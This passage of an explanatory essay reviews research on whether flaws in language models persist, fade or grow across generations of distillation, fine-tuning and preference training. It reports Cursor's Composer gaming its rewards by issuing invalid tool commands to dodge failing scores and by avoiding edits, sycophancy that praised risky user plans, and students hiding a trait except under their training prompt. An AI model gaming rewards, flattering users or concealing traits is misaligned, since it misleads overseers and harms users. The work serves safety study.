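Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the noise's strength and $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher to discard. With $\alpha$ at 0 the student is an exact copy, and with both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 1 it is a random network. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the student to match the teacher again. More damage made the removal more durable but took longer to repair. At the method's strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute.

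In a more realistic test, the team removed knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They shrank its weights by a quarter, added no noise, and repaired it with a tiny fraction of its pretraining data. The repaired model relearned the dangerous material more slowly, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.9% on average.

These results seem to conflict with *Imprinting*, where distillation preserved the unwanted trait. The likely explanation is that distillation copies what a teacher's outputs show. The suppressed model no longer produced useful Korean, so a fresh student could not learn the language from its outputs. The harm-accepting teacher's disposition still affected about one token in 50, which was enough to pass it on. A developer who wants to use distillation to remove a flaw therefore has to correct the teacher thoroughly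 first. The retrained Qwen student, with its remaining 12.8-point gap, would probably pass on some of its flaw if it became a teacher.

Lee and colleagues removed abilities, but a disposition may be harder to keep out of the student. A teacher that behaves well in chats but sabotages coding tasks might pass on little of the sabotage through its chat answers. But a developer building a coding agent would also want to train on the teacher's answers to coding tasks, where the flaw would show.

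Most successor models are not fresh networks when they start learning from a teacher. A new base model has already trained on trillions of tokens of web text, so it can learn an ability from that text even if the ability was removed from its teacher. A developer who continues training a finished model keeps the old weights, and with them any behavior that earlier corrections only suppressed.

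## Do flaws fade, hold steady or grow over many generations?

Tang and Yen tracked a flaw from a teacher to one student and through one round of retraining. Commercial models belong to longer lineages, in which each model supplies answers or weights for the next, so small decreases or increases in a flaw can compound. If each student has 70% of its teacher's excess flaw, the fifth student has 17% of the original excess, but if each has 110%, the fifth has 161%.

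### Restarting every generation from the same model

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The traits included sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity, and a habit of giving reckless financial advice, which served as the test of misalignment. The basic procedure had four steps:

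1. Fine-tune an initial model on a small set of examples that show the trait. The result is the seed model.
2. Ask the seed model for advice on everyday problems and keep its answers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers.
4. Collect answers from the new model, train another fresh copy on them, and repeat.

Only text passes from one generation to the next. An AI judge scored each model's answers from 1 to 100 for the trait. The team counted a trait as growing if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

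Traits mostly held steady or decayed. Each fresh copy has to learn the trait again from a limited number of examples, and anything it fails to learn is lost to later generations. Models copied traits better when they had more examples. With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, a gushing, mystical manner that the team calls "bliss" stayed roughly constant without growing, and in one set of runs it lasted at least 20 generations.

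When growth did occur, small changes to the setup often eliminated it. Superstitious optimism grew in a lineage whose seed model had learned from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. The team repeated several settings that had produced growth, changing only the random seeds. Growth recurred in 43 of 170 attempts that kept the original seed model and in one of 170 that retrained it. The second figure probably overstates this sensitivity, because some retrained seed models never properly acquired the trait and so had little to pass on.

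Roe and colleagues also ran a version meant to resemble pretraining on web text. Each model wrote documents from neutral openings, such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and the next fresh copy trained on those documents. The trait grew in 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, two for misalignment and five for pessimism about Nvidia's shares. In the clearest cases, each generation trained on only 30 documents, and raising the number to 50 stopped the growth.

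When a flaw grew over generations, the models' writing usually deteriorated. One optimistic lineage ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emojis, which any developer would notice. Sycophancy was a worrying exception. In the few lineages where it grew, the models stayed fluent, though their praise became repetitive, and they applauded users who planned to stop their medication or max out their credit cards.

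Verbal habits may also grow over generations where broader traits would fade. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) tracked 17 features of language over 11 rounds of self-training in five models of up to 2.8 billion weights. Surface markers became more common, while deeper grammatical structures tended to die out. A tic like the goblins is closer to a surface marker, so it could become more common too.

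### Ten generations of number lists

The answers in those experiments openly showed the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the single-step experiments on subliminal learning by testing whether a trait can survive many generations when no answer mentions it.

Researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that praised owls, then had this teacher continue 30,000 lists of numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained a word. The researchers trained the first student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining lists. That student wrote lists for the second student, and so on for ten generations. The researchers ran three such lineages and tested every model on 20 questions that invited it to choose an animal.

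The teachers named the owl in every answer. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 attempts. The first step differs from the rest, because the teacher learned from text about owls and every later model learned from numbers. Over the nine steps after that, the average factor per generation was

$$\left(\frac{0.211}{0.556}\right)^{1/9} \approx 0.90$$

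which gives a half-life of about 6.4 generations. At that rate, owls would still appear in about 2.5% of answers after 30 generations.

The decay may not continue at that rate. The factor was 0.86 between the first and fifth generations and 0.93 between the fifth and tenth, so the decay was slowing. A curve that levels off at about 23% fits the ten points slightly better than one that falls to zero. Vo and colleagues treat this plateau only as a hypothesis, since ten noisy points from linked generations cannot distinguish it from a very slow decay.

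These lineages were also favourable cases, because two of the three started from teachers that the team had chosen for the high share of their number lists that passed the filter. The team had trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. All eight named the owl every time, but their pass rates ranged from 1.5% to 97%, because some kept writing words when asked for numbers. The teacher with the lowest rate produced only 444 usable lists, and its first student hardly ever named an owl.

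The shortage of data alone could explain that failure. When the team trained a student on only 444 lists from one of the successful teachers, owl answers fell from 37% to 4%. A filter can therefore stop a trait from passing to the next generation by leaving too little training data, even if it fails to remove the signal that carries the trait.

### A trait that stays inside the model

Vo and colleagues also looked for the preference in the models' internal activity. They gave each teacher and the original model the same questions about animals, recorded the activity at the end of each question, and averaged the difference. The result is a direction, $v$, in which the owl training had moved the teacher. For a later model $M$ and a question $q$, the probe score is

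$$v \cdot \left[h(M,q) - h(\text{original},q)\right]$$

where $h$ is the recorded activity and $v$ has length 1. The score measures how far the later model has moved from the original in the teacher's direction. To judge one lineage, the team built $v$ from the other two lineages' teachers, so that a high score could not come from peculiarities of the lineage's own teacher.

The tenth students still scored about 0.58 of their teachers' value, although they named owls only 21% as often. The score fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 in the first step and then declined slowly. If the trend in the first ten generations continued, the hundredth students would score 0.45.

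All the students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When the team removed it, the tenth students named the owl in none of 180 answers. Their teachers still named it in 75% to 87% of answers, so the test could detect the habit without the prompt. The students' probe scores also fell to about 27% of their teachers' scores, but stayed above zero on every question.

A positive score is weak evidence of a preference for owls in particular, because a direction built only from facts about dolphins also gave positive scores. The lineage that failed to pass on the owl habit also scored positive when the team tested it with the default prompt. A second experiment is more convincing. The team took the difference in activity between a tenth-generation student and the original model, then added that difference to the original model's activity while the model wrote its answers. Without any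 system prompt, the original model named the owl in 18.9% of answers. When the team repeated the procedure with a student from a lineage that never had an owl teacher, no answers named the owl.

The tenth student could therefore still produce the behaviour, even though it never did so in one setting. The simplest explanation is that the students had learned to express the preference only under the prompt used in their training. A developer might think such a student was free of the trait and use it as a teacher. Nobody has yet tested whether a student that shows no sign of a trait can still pass it on.

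### Carrying the weights forward

Traits grew much more readily when Roe and colleagues stopped restarting and also changed the training method to preference optimisation:

1. Train the initial model to prefer examples of the trait to its own ordinary answers. The result is the seed model.
2. Collect new answers from the latest model and from the initial model.
3. Continue training the latest model, treating its own answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected.
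4. Repeat with the model that results.

The procedure simulates a company that keeps updating one model for users who always prefer the newest version. Bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly across a wide range of settings, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly rose. The team did not test sycophancy this way. Sentences became much shorter, but answers remained fairly coherent, so a developer would have less warning than with the emojis.

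When the team used the same kind of preference pairs but restarted from the initial model for each generation, growth mostly disappeared. Scores still rose in one setting, which combined a constant learning rate with a large set of pairs in each generation, but they stopped rising after the second generation.

Restarting each round from the initial model can make a trait fade when it would otherwise grow. Let $d$ be how far the trait has moved from its level in the initial model, and suppose one round of training moves a model by $g \times d$, since a larger difference between preferred and rejected answers gives a stronger push. A restarted model ends at $gd$. A model that keeps its weights already has $d$ and adds the push, ending at $(1+g)d$. If $g$ is 0.5, three rounds turn a starting value of 1 into 0.125 with restarts and 3.4 without them. In practice, the growth must stop once every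 answer shows the trait.

Keeping the weights is not enough by itself. When the team continued training one model on its own documents, with no rejected answers for contrast, no trait grew. This is what theory predicts. If a model assigns probability $p(y)$ to answer $y$, ordinary fine-tuning on its own answers pushes its weights, on average, by

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = 0$$

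because the probabilities always add up to 1. The model already matches its own output, so only chance moves it. Preference pairs supply a consistent push, and the retained weights let the pushes accumulate.

The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model also gives less protection, because developers who repeat preference optimisation typically use each round's result as the next round's reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that a bias introduced by noisy preferences in one round then becomes part of the reference for the next.

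Repeated rounds of training can also remove a flaw if the preferences disfavor it. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that, under ideal conditions, each round brings the model closer to the one that best satisfies those preferences. Roe and colleagues' procedure always favored the trait, so it could only show the trait growing.

Real preferences are less consistent, and developers often train a reward model to predict them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared restarting with continuing in that setting in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, they trained a much smaller reward model to predict the large model's choices, then trained a language model with 410 million weights to score well on the small one. A language model trained too hard on such a score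 learns to exploit the score's errors.

Restarting from the same fine-tuned model in every round was the most reliable method. Models that continued from the previous round were overtrained again in the second round and did not recover. Their average score from the large model never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the smaller reward models were improving. Starting from a blend of old and new weights helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

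The best results came from restarting the language model each round while training each new reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far. This lets a developer keep what it has learned about good answers without keeping a model that learned from bad scores. But every round then has to repeat earlier progress, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge limits how far the model can improve.

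### What selection adds

Restarting protects a lineage less well if someone chooses which answers the next model learns from. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the one that a user enlarges may end up in a public training set. Developers similarly keep the answers that score well. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when a lineage trains repeatedly on chosen outputs. If people choose from a large pool and each model copies the chosen outputs perfectly, then after $t$ generations

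$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(t\,r(x)\right)$$

where $r(x)$ measures how much people like output $x$. This is the solution for reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight $b$, with $b$ equal to $1/t$. Ten generations of selection therefore have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with a tenth of the penalty, even though no model in the lineage ever receives a reward and no weights carry over.

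Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and people like those answers 0.2 more on this scale. Selection multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22, in each generation. Flattery reaches 65% of answers after ten generations and 93% after 20. Choosing from small pools slows this down, since picking one of four outputs can at most quadruple an output's share in a generation.

The formula assumes perfect copying, while real students lose some of what their teachers show. A simple model combines the two effects. Let $d$ be the flaw's log-odds compared with the initial model, $f$ the fraction that survives each copy, and $s$ the amount that selection adds each time. After $t$ generations,

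$$d_t = f^t d_0 + s\,\frac{1 - f^t}{1 - f}$$

The first term is what remains of the original teacher's flaw, and the second comes from selection, which is part of the shared recipe. If $d_0$ is 2, $f$ is 0.9 and $s$ is 0.2, the flaw stays at 2 in every generation. By the tenth, only 0.7 of that comes from the original teacher and 1.3 comes from selection. A developer who saw the same flaw rate in ten successive models might wrongly conclude that the tenth had inherited all of it from the original teacher.

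Selection against the flaw works the same way. If $s$ is −0.2, the flaw returns to the initial model's level after about seven generations and then falls below it. Neither Roe and colleagues nor Vo and colleagues tried to correct the traits between generations, so their results apply to flaws that a developer has not noticed or has chosen not to fix.

Two groups often select the outputs that later models train on. In Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues' *The Alignment Game* (2025), a model's owner first chooses which outputs to train on, and the public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share. If both groups have the same favourites, successive models concentrate on those outputs exponentially fast. If they share only some favourites, the shared ones survive. If they share none, the owner's favourites that the public likes best survive.

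This implies that if a developer clearly selects against flattery, the developer's preference should prevail even if users enjoy being flattered. If the developer's graders rate flattering and honest answers equally, the users' preference determines the outcome. The first conclusion depends on how the theory weighs the two selections. If both fully shaped the next model, Ferbach and colleagues' formula would add the two preferences together, and a strong public preference for flattery could outweigh a developer's weak preference against it.

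The theory also predicts that when several answers tie as people's favourites, they keep their original proportions indefinitely. A quirk in the first model that nobody selects for or against would then never disappear, although imperfect copying should wear it down in practice. Falahati and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using only the length of its answers. When the model's owner and the public both wanted four words, its answers reached that length within ten rounds. When the owner wanted three or four words and the public wanted five or six, the answers settled at about four.

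Data from outside the lineage limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a bounded distance of the original data if each generation also trains on a fixed share of it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) measured a related effect in a tiny model of Darwin's prose, retrained from scratch in each generation. After six generations on purely synthetic text, the model's coverage of rare words fell to 4% of its starting value. With 30% fresh human text, coverage settled at 41%. This loss of rare material could also remove a rare flaw, though rare knowledge would be lost with it.

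### Which kind of lineage do developers build?

Developers who run new post-training on the same base model start again from that model, as most of these experiments do. OpenAI appears to have updated GPT-4o this way, but a trait could still pass from one update to the next through example answers written by existing models. Sycophancy surged within a single update in April 2025, so the surge did not need many generations.

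Switching to a new base model stops more inherited flaws than keeping the old one. Neither Roe and colleagues nor Vo and colleagues changed the base between generations. A preference passed on only through numbers would probably not survive a change of base, because that kind of transfer rarely works between models with different starting weights. Flaws visible in ordinary answers could persist, because they have spread between different companies' models. The goblin loop that OpenAI described, in which rewarded answers became fine-tuning examples, could also happen without shared weights.

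The experiments also used far less data than commercial training does. Roe and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 70 billion weights, but often on fewer than 100 examples per generation. Vo and colleagues tested one harmless preference in one model with 7 billion weights. Both teams used low-rank fine-tuning, which favours subliminal learning. The rate of 0.90 per generation, measured in three owl lineages, therefore can't be used to forecast flattery or cheating in commercial models.

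The risk that flaws accumulate is greatest when a developer keeps training a finished model, as Cursor does with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and releases a new version as often as every five hours, or about ten generations in two days.

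Composer learned to exploit these rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor then began counting these commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. It would have made fewer and fewer edits, but Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward for edits.

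Cursor tests each new version before release, which should catch sudden failures, but slow drift is harder to see. If an unnoticed reward raised the odds of some flaw by 1% with each update, no two successive versions would look different, but after a month of updates every five hours the odds would be about four times as high. A developer who updates a model this way would need to compare it regularly with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one.
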